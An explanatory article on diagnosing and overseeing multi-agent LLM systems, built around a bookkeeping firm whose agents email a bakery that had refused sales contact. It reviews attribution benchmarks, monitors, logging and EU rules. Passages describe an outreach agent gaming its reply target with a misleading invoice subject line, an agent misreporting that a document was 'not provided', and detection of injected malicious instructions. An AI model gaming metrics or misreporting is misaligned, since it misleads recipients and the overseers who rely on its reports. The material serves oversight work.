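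Finding rare faults requires a large collection of traces. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad group and 81% of the specific types, but finding 99% of the specific types took 2,000 runs. Poor information sharing, the kind of fault that led to the email to Corin Bakery, was among the rarest.

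### Agents with private information

MAST covers agents that work towards the same goal. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that work for different people or organisations. Each agent ran in a sealed environment, had documents and instructions the other agents couldn't see, and could communicate with the others only by sending messages. The researchers, most of them at Salesforce, recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, customer records and contract negotiation. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

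They identified 20 failure modes in four categories:

- **Discovery and delegation:** an agent doesn't contact the agent that could help, or passes on a task incorrectly.
- **Grounding and consistency:** agents act on wrong or outdated information about each other, or file records that disagree.
- **Verification:** an agent relies on a claim without checking it.
- **Conduct and fidelity:** an agent breaks the limits set by the person it works for, or the rules of the exchange.

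In one legal scenario, an agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. An outside observer can't tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without the logs of what each agent could access. The most consistent failures were in verification, where no agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source.

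Shekkizhar and colleagues designed the scenarios to diagnose failures, so the results don't show how common each failure mode is in ordinary use. Unlike the agents in those scenarios, the bookkeeping firm's six sub-agents all work for the same business. But each has information the others lack, and if Ana Reyes had her own digital assistant, the scheduling agent would be in exactly the situation the researchers studied.

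The email to Corin Bakery fits several categories. In MAST it looks like information withholding, which *LumiMAS* (2025) defines as a failure to share critical data across agents. It is also a design fault, because the prospecting agent's brief had no column for the bakery's request, and a verification fault, because nobody checked the website before the email went out. In the taxonomy of Shekkizhar and colleagues, the closest match is "scope distortion", where a delegated task drops or changes one of the original limits. The outreach agent received the rule against writing to companies that had refused sales messages, but the agent that read the refusal did not.

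The misleading subject line is harder to classify. The outreach agent didn't disobey its task specification, since the brief asked for 100 replies and it got them. Task derailment means deviating from the intended goal, so it applies only if that goal was the owner's ten clients rather than the 100 replies. Verification fits better, because no agent compared the replies with the meetings that followed. Shekkizhar and colleagues judge each agent by the interests of the person it works for, so they would probably count the subject line as a failure of conduct.

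### The right agent and the right step

These categories describe a failure without identifying the agent that the developer should repair. That is the job of failure attribution, which looks for the agent and the step that caused a failed result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause by asking what would have happened if an agent had acted correctly. Let *τ* be the trace of a run and *Z*(*τ*) its result, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Let *τ*′ be the same run with agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* corrected. Then

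Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0, and otherwise 0

A mistake is a decisive error (Δ = 1) if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Two scores measure how well a method finds that cause. Agent accuracy is the share of failures for which the method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it identifies the exact step. Suppose the firm had added a sixth column for contact restrictions, and the system had still written to the bakery.

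| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Sends the prospecting agent a brief with the new column |
| 2 | Prospecting | Opens the contact page, which contains the request |
| 3 | Prospecting | Enters "none" under contact restrictions |
| 4 | Prospecting | Returns the finished row |
| 5 | Qualification | Approves the bakery |
| 6 | Outreach | Finds no refusal in the database and sends the email |

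The decisive error is the prospecting agent's entry at step 3. A method that picks step 4 gets the agent right but the step wrong, and one that picks step 6 gets both wrong. If a method picked the right agent but the wrong step in every failed run, its agent accuracy would be 100% and its step accuracy 0%. Guessing randomly among the six steps would find the right agent half the time, but the right step only 17% of the time.

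### The Who&When benchmark

To test attribution, Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program generated 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. The questions came from GAIA and a similar benchmark, AssistantBench.

Three experts labelled the decisive errors. In many runs several agents had made mistakes, so the experts had to judge which mistake mattered most. If an agent had used the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. At that rate, tracing the 285 faulty messages estimated earlier for the client acquisition run would take about 130 hours.

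Zhang and colleagues then gave the job to language models. In one method, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. In a third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, stronger reasoning models of the time, were not good enough for practical use either.

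### Methods that follow the error

By October 2026, the published scores were much higher. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared their method, EMFA, with ten others in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. The table shows a selection of the results and lists the 58 Magentic-One traces, which are mostly longer, separately from the 126 traces of the generated systems.

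| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| Whole log at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| One step at a time | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| GraphTracer | 69.7% | 28.0% | 67.4% | 44.4% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

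On the generated systems, the two simple prompting methods found the right step less often than random guessing. The newer methods do better mainly because they don't treat the log as a flat list of steps. GraphTracer uses a model trained for attribution and follows how information moves between agents. CHIEF arranges the run as a graph of causes and ranks the possible errors. AgenTracer, another trained model, learned from traces of failures whose causes were known. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers obtained these traces by planting faults in runs and by replaying runs with changes.

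EMFA starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, such as the email to the bakery. It works backwards through the steps that supplied information to that one, here the qualification verdict, the row and the contact page. Then it goes through the same steps in order and has a language model mark where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same thing without progress. This gives up to four candidate steps. For each, the model judges whether correcting it would have prevented the failure, and EMFA picks one. Without the search for loops, step accuracy on the generated systems fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

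The ranking of the best methods is uncertain. EMFA leads CHIEF by two of the 58 Magentic-One traces, and some of the competitors' scores come from their own papers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tried to rebuild four of the newer methods, including GraphTracer and AgenTracer, and could not match the published results.

Stronger models may also make some of these methods unnecessary. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models with plain prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of traces from the generated systems, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39.3% of those from Magentic-One. Both scores are higher than EMFA's, but the percentages imply that the test used only 63 and 28 traces respectively, about half of the Who&When benchmark. The benchmark has also been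 public since 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on some of its answers. Even if the scores are accurate, a developer relying on these models would still look at the wrong step in about half of the easier cases and most of the harder ones.

### How much of the record the investigator can see

Who&When records each agent's output but not its input. Without the prospecting agent's brief, nobody can tell whether that agent ignored a column for contact restrictions or never had one. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of the 184 failures, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

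They therefore built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs of three systems. A program between the agents and the language model recorded every request and response. Each trace contains the agents' inputs and outputs, their tool use, and a description of the system with its roles, prompts and code. Three experts labelled the agent and step that caused each failure. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa.

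The main experiment removed parts of this record. An agent based on GPT-4o could look through the trace, open individual steps and then name the cause.

| What the agent could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No system description | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve step accuracy by 76% and agent accuracy by 22%. These figures are correct as relative gains over the output-only trace:

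(0.30 − 0.17) / 0.17 = 0.76 and (0.66 − 0.54) / 0.54 = 0.22

But another passage in the paper wrongly calls the same figures an "accuracy drop". Relative to accuracy with the full trace, the drop is 43% for steps (0.13 / 0.30) and 18% for agents (0.12 / 0.66). In percentage points, the drops are almost equal, at 13 and 12. The relative drop is larger for steps mainly because step accuracy started lower.

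It also makes sense that step accuracy would depend more on the missing information. An agent's role and output are often enough to identify it. If a final answer cites the wrong web page, for example, the web agent is an obvious suspect. But finding the exact step requires knowing what the agent had read at that moment and whether the mistake was already in its input.

Rerunning the system helped a little more. A second method proposed up to three possible causes, replayed the run to each suspected step, changed the agent's input to prevent the mistake, and observed the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and left agent accuracy almost unchanged. The method didn't continue each run to the end because many failures came from the design of the whole system, so correcting one step might not have led to success. In the client acquisition run, replaying an email would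 also require simulating the recipient's reply.

Most of these tests gave the investigating agent either the correct answer to the original task or the results of the software tests. Without that information, step accuracy on full traces fell to 26.1%. The bookkeeping firm would not have such information either, because no one can look up how many clients a flawless run would have won.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 8% for the third of failures that began earliest, compared with 52% for the third that began latest. A bad division of the goal may cause no visible problem until much later, after several agents have built on it. The orchestrator's assumption about the reply rate was this kind of mistake.

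SWE-Agent, one of the three systems in TraceElephant, has a single agent, and Chen and colleagues treated its planning and tool-use functions as separate components. Step accuracy on its full traces was 29.6%, about the same as for the two multi-agent systems (30.6% and 30.8%). The tasks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that finding the decisive step in a long run is difficult even when one agent does all the work.

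### What the model's activations contain

Zheng and colleagues asked whether weak attribution comes from missing information or from a failure to use it. As a language model reads a trace, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each step a score based on its activations *x*:

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Training on labelled failures sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the step with the highest score is the prediction. The seven open models in the study had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, making them far smaller than those in commercial products. On traces from the generated systems, the best prompt for each model found the right step 11% to 24% of the time, while the probes found it 37% to 48% of the time. On the Magentic-One traces, the best prompts found it 4% to 18% of the time and the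 probes 18% to 29%.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but the experiment doesn't fully support that name. The probes learned from labelled examples in the same benchmark and the prompted models didn't, so a probe may have learned where the decisive step usually falls in a trace, or what kind of text it usually contains. Testing a classifier that uses only the position of each step would show how much of the gap position explains.

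A second experiment tested whether the model's own answer could use more of this information. It relied on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text affects the next word. Some heads gave most weight to the failing step, while others strongly influenced the answer. In a technique called grafting, the researchers used the first group's votes to choose a step, then added a signal for that step to the second group. Grafting beat the best prompt on step accuracy in all 14 combinations of model and trace type, reaching 22% to 38% on the generated systems. In three of the 14, though, it identified the right agent less often.

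Both techniques require access to the model's internal calculations. A firm that uses a commercial model over the internet normally lacks this access, although the company that runs the model could offer attribution as a service. It is also unclear whether the gap exists in larger models, because several of them already match or beat the small models' probes when they answer the question directly.

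### Is there always one responsible step?

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct answer. People often, but not always, agree on it. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently picked the same point of failure in 73.9% of 536 cases, and at least two agreed in 95.9%.

Part of the disagreement comes from different rules for assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues choose the point at which failure becomes inevitable, so they blame a later agent that was supposed to catch the mistake but missed it. If a research agent invents a fact and a fact-checker approves it, Zhang and colleagues would blame the research agent, while Chen and colleagues would blame the fact-checker.

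Any of three agents could be responsible for the original email to Corin Bakery. The orchestrator arguably made the earliest decisive error, because a brief with a column for contact restrictions would have prevented the email. Under the second rule, the outreach agent is likely responsible, since it was supposed to avoid companies that had refused but looked only in the database. Someone who asks where the information was lost would blame the prospecting agent, the only one that read the request.

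Whether a failure has a decisive error can depend on how the term is defined. Suppose the prospecting agent records the wrong contact person at a company, the outreach agent quotes twice the correct price, and either mistake is enough to lose the client. Liao and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it and letting the run continue as before turns the failure into a success. Neither mistake meets this definition, because the other would still lose the client. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later steps, which makes the first mistake decisive.

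When the two market-segment agents both write to Ana Reyes, neither makes an obvious mistake. A method that must name one agent and one step will still pick one of them. It would be more useful to report that the shared list had no lock.

### Credit and blame depend on the question

A developer may also want to know which agents help or harm the system over many runs. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that the answer depends on how the developer changes each agent, which combinations of agents the test includes, and which result it measures. They tested teams of agents on four benchmarks, including PlanCraft and WorkBench, mainly with GPT-5.4.

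The simplest test, called leave-one-out, removes one agent and measures how much worse the team does. It can undervalue agents that do the same job. Suppose a team has two identical email agents, A and B, and succeeds if at least one of them is present. Let *v* be 1 for success and 0 for failure. A's leave-one-out contribution is

*v*(A and B) − *v*(B alone) = 1 − 1 = 0

B also gets zero, although the team would fail without both. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. A joins first half the time and second half the time, so its value is

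½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The same thing happened in the WorkBench teams, where two agents shared the handling of customer records and email. Leave-one-out gave most agents almost no credit, while the Shapley value credited them for what they contributed in smaller teams. In many other cases the two methods ranked the agents similarly, and leave-one-out used between about half and a twelfth as many tokens.

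How much credit an agent gets also depends on the type of change being tested. Removing the orchestrator from a centralized team can stop the whole system, so the orchestrator gets much of the credit in a removal test. When Lu and colleagues instead kept every role and gave one agent a different language model, the credit was spread much more evenly among the agents. The orchestrator's role can therefore be essential even if it matters little which model fills it.

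Asking a language model what would have happened without a certain agent takes less compute. On PlanCraft, these predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. A stronger model did no better. Attribution methods such as EMFA may have the same problem because they also rely on a model's judgement of what would have happened, although judging the repair of one step may be easier than judging the removal of an agent.

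Whether an agent gets credit or blame can depend on how success is measured. Lu and colleagues studied a team of medical agents, replacing the model behind one agent at a time. The agents' ranking by effect on diagnostic accuracy was almost the reverse of their ranking by effect on ethical reasoning. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but improved ethical reasoning the most.

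The bookkeeping firm would have the same problem with its outreach agent. The misleading subject line added 40 replies but no clients, so the agent deserves credit for it only if the owner counts replies. If the owner counts complaints, the agent probably did harm.

Lu and colleagues recommend testing the kind of change the developer plans to make. When they used a removal test to choose one agent's instructions to improve, the average success rate was 44.2%, compared with 48.0% when they used a leave-one-out test based on the effect of improved instructions. To prevent another email like the one to Corin Bakery, the firm could test adding a sixth column to the prospecting agent's brief against telling the outreach agent to read each prospect's website, and count how many unwanted emails each change would have stopped.

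## What can make the work of many agents visible again, and at what cost?

An investigator can use only the records that somebody decided to keep before the failure. The records worth keeping depend on who will need them, and people who build multi-agent systems disagree about which those are. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 of these builders, all at one large, unnamed technology company.

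### Developers, users and auditors

Eight of the 13 participants had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. Each had built at least a prototype of a multi-agent tool and used it in their daily work. Only one interview question asked about transparency directly, but participants kept returning to it unprompted. The researchers identified 89 recurring ideas in nine hours of recordings.

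Participants meant three different things by transparency. For developers, it meant seeing exactly what was in an agent's context when it made a decision, so they could find and fix faults. For users, it meant knowing what the system can and can't do, and seeing a short summary of its work or a picture of how the agents communicate. One participant suggested showing the messages as a group chat, or as a flow diagram if the agents follow a business process. For governance, it meant being able to show where data came from and how the system reached an answer. These needs can conflict. A full log would overwhelm the owner of the bookkeeping firm, while a summary that suits the owner may leave out what an auditor needs.

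All three meanings concern people who build, use or supervise the system. The email to Corin Bakery also raises questions for the bakery itself.

| Person | Question about the email | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which agent read the request, and where did it get lost? | Every agent's full input and output |
| Firm's owner | Is the system writing to people it shouldn't? | A short report of refusals and complaints |
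| Auditor | Was there a rule against this, and who was responsible for applying it? | The goal, the briefs, the checks and the names of the people in charge |
| Corin Bakery | Who wrote to us, and where did they get our address? | A notice in the email |

The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant. Businesses need transparency before they can trust a system and build their work around it, but they first want proof that the system works. They therefore tend to ask for transparency only once they depend on the system. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then it may be too late, because nobody can recover a web page or a brief that the software never stored. If the bookkeeping firm switched on full tracing after the bakery complained, it could explain later unwanted emails but not the one that prompted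 the complaint.

The study shows what some early builders want but doesn't show what works. Its thirteen participants came from one company, so they can't represent smaller firms, and they included no regulators or recipients of messages. Naik and colleagues note that they collected perceptions and didn't measure how transparent any system was.

### What a full trace contains

*LumiMAS*, a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, includes a logging layer that works with different agent-building kits. The researchers tested it on CrewAI and LangGraph. The layer records when the whole run and each agent start and finish, as well as every call to a language model or a tool. Each entry includes operational data, such as the number of tokens used, and text from the agents' exchanges with the model.

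In tests by Chen and colleagues, full traces made the decisive step easier to find. But a log detailed enough to repeat a decision may not be enough to judge it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a payment that a fraud detection model scores at 0.72. The firm reviews payments that score 0.75 or higher, so this one goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. Anyone with the model and the payment data can reproduce the score, but to judge the decision, an investigator also has to know the threshold, why the firm set it there and whether it suited that type of payment.

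Solozobov proposes a decision record with six parts: the context, the logic, the boundary with other systems, indicators of quality, any human override, and the time with protection against tampering. He judges that a rule-based program fills in five of the six almost automatically, while a system of agents can't fully provide any of them without changes to the scheme. He analysed types of system and didn't test real ones, so these ratings are one researcher's argument about where records will be incomplete.

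### From one email back to the goal

A delegation record adds links to the trace, showing who assigned each piece of work and what information it used. For the email to Corin Bakery, it could look like this:

| Entry | Made by | Assigned in | Based on | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Owner | – | – | Goal: win 10 new clients this quarter for no more than $10,000 |
| 2 | Orchestrator | 1 | 1 | Plan: four assumed rates, 5,000 companies, 2,000 messages, 100 replies |
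| 3 | Orchestrator | 1 | 2 | Prospecting brief: return name, size, contact person, email address and reason for inclusion |
| 4 | Prospecting agent | 3 | – | Copy of the bakery's contact page, including "Please do not contact us with sales offers" |
| 5 | Prospecting agent | 3 | 4 | The bakery's row, with five columns |
| 6 | Orchestrator | 1 | 2 | Qualification brief: three criteria |
| 7 | Qualification agent | 6 | 5 | Verdict: qualified |
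| 8 | Orchestrator | 1 | 2 | Outreach brief: send 2,000 messages, get 100 replies, never write to anyone who has refused |
| 9 | Outreach agent | 8 | 7 | Search of the customer database: no refusal found |
| 10 | Outreach agent | 8 | 7, 9 | Email sent to the bakery |

Each entry would also store the time, the version of the model and the person responsible for the agent.

An auditor starts at the email (10) and follows the "assigned in" column to the outreach brief (8) and then to the owner's goal (1). The brief is based on the plan (2), which explains why the agent was trying to get 100 replies. To check the evidence, the auditor follows the "based on" column from the email to the verdict (7), the row (5) and the contact page (4). The request is on the page but not in the row, so the system lost it between the two. This happened because the prospecting brief (3) has no column for contact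 restrictions.

Software can create most of these links automatically. Anthropic's agent-building kit already marks each message with the call that started the sub-agent, which supplies much of the "assigned in" column. The "based on" column is harder to fill because software can record which pages were in an agent's input, but not which of them influenced its answer. The prospecting agent read about a dozen pages on each company, so a complete entry 5 would list all of them.

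The record also doesn't flag missing facts. The auditor finds the bakery's request quickly because the complaint shows which email to start from. Without a complaint, somebody would have to compare thousands of rows with their source pages to find the omission. This record is hypothetical, and no test has shown how much time it would save.

### An identity for each agent

The firm can give each sub-agent its own account, with only the permissions it needs, instead of letting them all share the owner's login. The prospecting agent might be allowed to read websites but not send mail, and the scheduling agent might be allowed to see the staff's calendars but not the price list. A register would link each account to an employee who can suspend the agent and has to answer questions about it.

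Credentials can also show when one agent delegates to another. The owner would give the orchestrator a digital pass, and the orchestrator would issue a narrower one to the outreach agent, valid only for sending bookkeeping offers until the end of the quarter. The mail system would then log both the agent that sent the message and the agent or person it acted for. OAuth, a standard that many online services use to grant access, has an extension that can express such a chain. Applying it to every sub-agent is still mostly a proposal, and no one appears to have measured how much it helps investigators. It also adds work, because somebody has to issue, renew and cancel the passes.

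Naming an employee in the register doesn't establish who is legally responsible. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a business that decides to use an AI system, and for what purpose, counts as its deployer even if it has no technical control over the system. Employees who operate the system on the business's instructions don't count as separate deployers. A firm that only commissions an advertising agency, and leaves it to the agency whether and how to use AI, isn't a deployer. If the bookkeeping firm hired an agency to find clients, the register would need to show which of the two controlled the use of each agent.

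An identity proves which account acted, but not whether the agent acted well. The outreach agent could send the email with the misleading invoice subject line from a valid account.

### Checks at handoffs

A check at a handoff can stop a mistake before the next agent builds on it. For the outreach agent, ordinary code could apply this rule:

send only if verdict = "qualified" and contact restriction = "none found" and a copy of the contact page exists and the address is not on the refusal list

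An empty field, or the value "unknown", would block the message. The rule should be built into the software, not just written in a brief, because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often don't check each other's claims.

Code can confirm that the field contains "none found", but not that the entry is true. If the prospecting agent had overlooked the request and entered "none found", the message would still go out. A separate agent could compare the entry with the stored contact page. This would add little reading, with one page for each of the 2,000 qualified companies, compared with the 60,000 pages that the prospecting agent read. But it would miss the error if the request is on another page or if the checking agent overlooks it too.

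These checks also make a firm miss some opportunities. Some companies have no contact page, and the rule would block messages to all of them until a person looked at each case. A firm could run a trial on a few hundred companies to find out how many good prospects it would lose this way.

### Automated monitoring

Handoff rules cover only the faults that somebody anticipated. *LumiMAS* takes a different approach and looks for runs that differ from normal ones. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses data and then tries to restore it. After training on normal runs, the autoencoder restores similar runs accurately and unusual ones badly. For a run with measurements *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and restored values *x*′₁ to *x*′ₙ, the error is

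error = [(*x*₁ − *x*′₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *x*′ₙ)²] / *n*

and the system raises an alarm when the error exceeds a set threshold. One version of the detector uses execution data, such as running time and token counts. Another uses the text the agents produce, converted into numbers that represent its meaning. A third combines both.

The researchers trained the detectors on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application, then tested them on 200 runs, half of them faulty. The table shows the share of runs that each detector classified correctly when the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The last column is for GPT-4o, which directly judged the agents' inputs and outputs.

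| Type of fault | Execution data | Text | Combined | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 75.5% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| Bias | 58.6% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 90.7% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 71.3% | 81.5% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94.3% | 91.0% | 94.1% | 54.7% |
| False information in the agents' database | 52.3% | 71.5% | 47.7% | 79.7% |
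| Average | 70.7% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 70.6% |

The average counts malicious user requests three times, because that row covers three different attacks. The researchers present the combined detector as the most stable, but by these figures the text detector did better on average and had a slightly lower false alarm rate (24.5% against 26.7%). On false database entries, the combined detector did worse than random guessing.

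The detectors' clearest advantage is speed. The combined detector took 0.057 seconds per run on average and used no tokens, while GPT-4o as judge took 8.4 seconds and used about 4,000 tokens. Speed matters less in client acquisition than in a live chat, since sending a sales email eight seconds later makes little difference.

False alarms are a bigger problem. In the earlier estimate for the invented run, 285 of the 2,000 messages contained or resulted from a mistake. On average, the combined detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs and raised false alarms on 26.7% of normal ones. At those rates, treating the work on each message as one run,

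real alarms = 0.768 × 285 = 219
false alarms = 0.267 × 1,715 = 458

A person would have to check 677 messages instead of 2,000, but two thirds of the 677 would be false alarms, and 66 faulty messages would raise no alarm. *LumiMAS* also has an agent that examines each alarm, which cut false alarms by about 60% on average. That would leave about 183 false alarms in this example, although the agent could also dismiss some real ones. This agent often mistook deliberate attacks for ordinary invented facts. Another agent then looks for the source of the fault, and it did best on attacks from outside.

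The bookkeeping firm's faults differ from those in the test. *LumiMAS* would probably miss the email to Corin Bakery, because the prospecting agent left contact restrictions out of every row, so their absence was normal. The invoice subject line would be easier to detect, since its text differs from the first 1,000 messages.

Training takes only about 70 minutes on an ordinary processor, but the firm would first need a large collection of normal runs, and some faulty ones to set the threshold. It would have to retrain after replacing a tool, but usually not after rewording a task without changing its meaning. An orchestrator that designs new sub-agents for every goal may never produce enough similar runs to define what is normal. The agents in the tests ran on GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, models from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may differ with current models.

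### The price of human approval

The owner could approve every message before it goes out. At one minute per message, reading them would take 33 hours over the quarter, or about two and a half hours a week. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the reading would cost $1,000, a tenth of the budget.

It would prevent only one of the two faults in the example. Anyone who reads "Question about your unpaid invoice" can see that it is misleading. But the email to Corin Bakery looks acceptable unless the reviewer also opens the bakery's contact page. Allowing three minutes per message for this check raises the total to 100 hours and $3,000.

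| What the owner checks | Time | Cost | Misleading subject line | Email to the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 33 hours | $1,000 | Visible | Looks normal |
| Every message and contact page | 100 hours | $3,000 | Visible | Visible |
| 100 random messages and contact pages | 5 hours | $150 | Almost certain to be in the sample | 5% chance of being in the sample |
| The plan, the briefs and every new subject line, about 20 items at five minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes | $50 | Visible before use | Preventable if the owner notices the missing column |

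Sampling works well for frequent faults and badly for rare ones. If ten of the 2,000 messages went to companies that had asked not to receive sales offers, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 40% of the time:

1 − (1 − 100/2,000)¹⁰ = 0.40

Approving the plan, the briefs and the subject lines takes by far the least work, because each of these decisions affects hundreds or thousands of messages. But it depends on the owner noticing a missing column, which is harder than noticing a bad sentence. Adding an automatic check of the contact pages would cover both faults with a small fraction of the work of reading everything.

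These times hold only if the reviewer doesn't start approving by reflex. A log that records only "approved" can't show whether this happened. Solozobov makes the same point about human overrides, where the record alone doesn't show whether the person used real judgement or acted mechanically. Storing how long each approval took and which pages the reviewer opened would give an auditor some indication, but it would also mean monitoring the reviewer.

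Approval also delays messages. If the owner reviews requests once a day, a message can wait almost 24 hours. This hardly matters for a first email to a stranger, but it matters more when Ana Reyes has asked for a price and is comparing several bookkeepers. The firm could let the outreach agent answer immediately from an approved price list and hold only first messages and unusual offers for approval.

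### Storage and privacy

Storing the text is cheap, even when the software records it wastefully. An agent's input grows as it works, so a log that saves the entire input at every step stores the early text again and again. If an agent reads *k* pages of *s* tokens each, the log contains

*s* × *k*(*k* + 1) / 2

tokens of page text. With 12 pages of 2,000 tokens, that is 156,000 tokens per company, although the pages contain only 24,000. For 5,000 companies, it comes to 780 million tokens, or about 3 gigabytes of plain text at four characters per token. Saving each page once and storing references to it would reduce this to about half a gigabyte. Either amount fits on a memory stick. Screenshots and recordings would need far more space.

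Solozobov's scheme has three levels of detail: a light record with only the required fields, a sampled record with some context, and a full record. A system with many more runs than the bookkeeping firm's might keep light records for most of them. The drawback is that someone may complain about a run that has no full record. If the firm kept full traces for a random 10% of companies, there would be a 90% chance that it had no copy of Corin Bakery's contact page.

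Privacy is a stronger reason to store less. The traces contain names, email addresses and correspondence, and a full copy in a log is another place they can leak from. The firm can limit access, replace names with codes in routine reports and delete most of the material after a fixed period. It should keep the list of refusals longer, because if Corin Bakery's refusal is deleted, an agent in the next run could write to the bakery again.

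Deletion can conflict with protection against tampering. Solozobov's record includes a hash chain, which makes later changes detectable. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. In a chain, each code *h* also depends on the one before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*entryᵢ*, *hᵢ*₋₁)

If someone removed the contact page from entry 4, the recomputed codes from entry 4 onwards would no longer match the stored ones. The firm can delete pages without breaking the chain if it puts only a hash of each page in the chain and stores the page itself separately. The chain can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, so the surrounding software should write the log, not the agents.

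### What the firm must tell people it contacts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including the work email address of an office manager such as Ana Reyes. If the GDPR applies to the bookkeeping firm and the firm found her details on a website, it must tell her by its first message who it is, why and on what legal basis it uses her data, where it got the data and what rights she has. A link to a privacy notice can provide most of this. The firm must also tell her clearly, and separately from other information, that she can object to direct marketing, and it must stop if she does. It doesn't normally have to explain how the agents chose her, because the rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. The ePrivacy Directive, which takes effect through national laws, also prohibits marketing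 emails that hide the sender or aren't recognisable as advertising, so the invoice subject line would probably be unlawful. Whether the firm needs consent before it emails a company depends on the country. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so the current text may differ.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, systems designed for a direct, two-way exchange with people must tell them from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *Is It A Bot?*, a legal briefing, says this covers agents that send emails for a business and that they must also disclose whom they act for. The duty falls on the system's provider, which is the company that sells it or, if the bookkeeping firm built it for its own use, the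 firm itself. The law firm Gleiss Lutz advises that, under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, providers should build the disclosure into any agent that might encounter a person. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists an exception for tools that assist a human who delivers the final response, but this may not cover an owner who clicks "approve" 2,000 times. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated text, with a narrow exemption for some business-to-business uses. Since 2 December 2026, this requirement has also applied to systems that were on the market before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.
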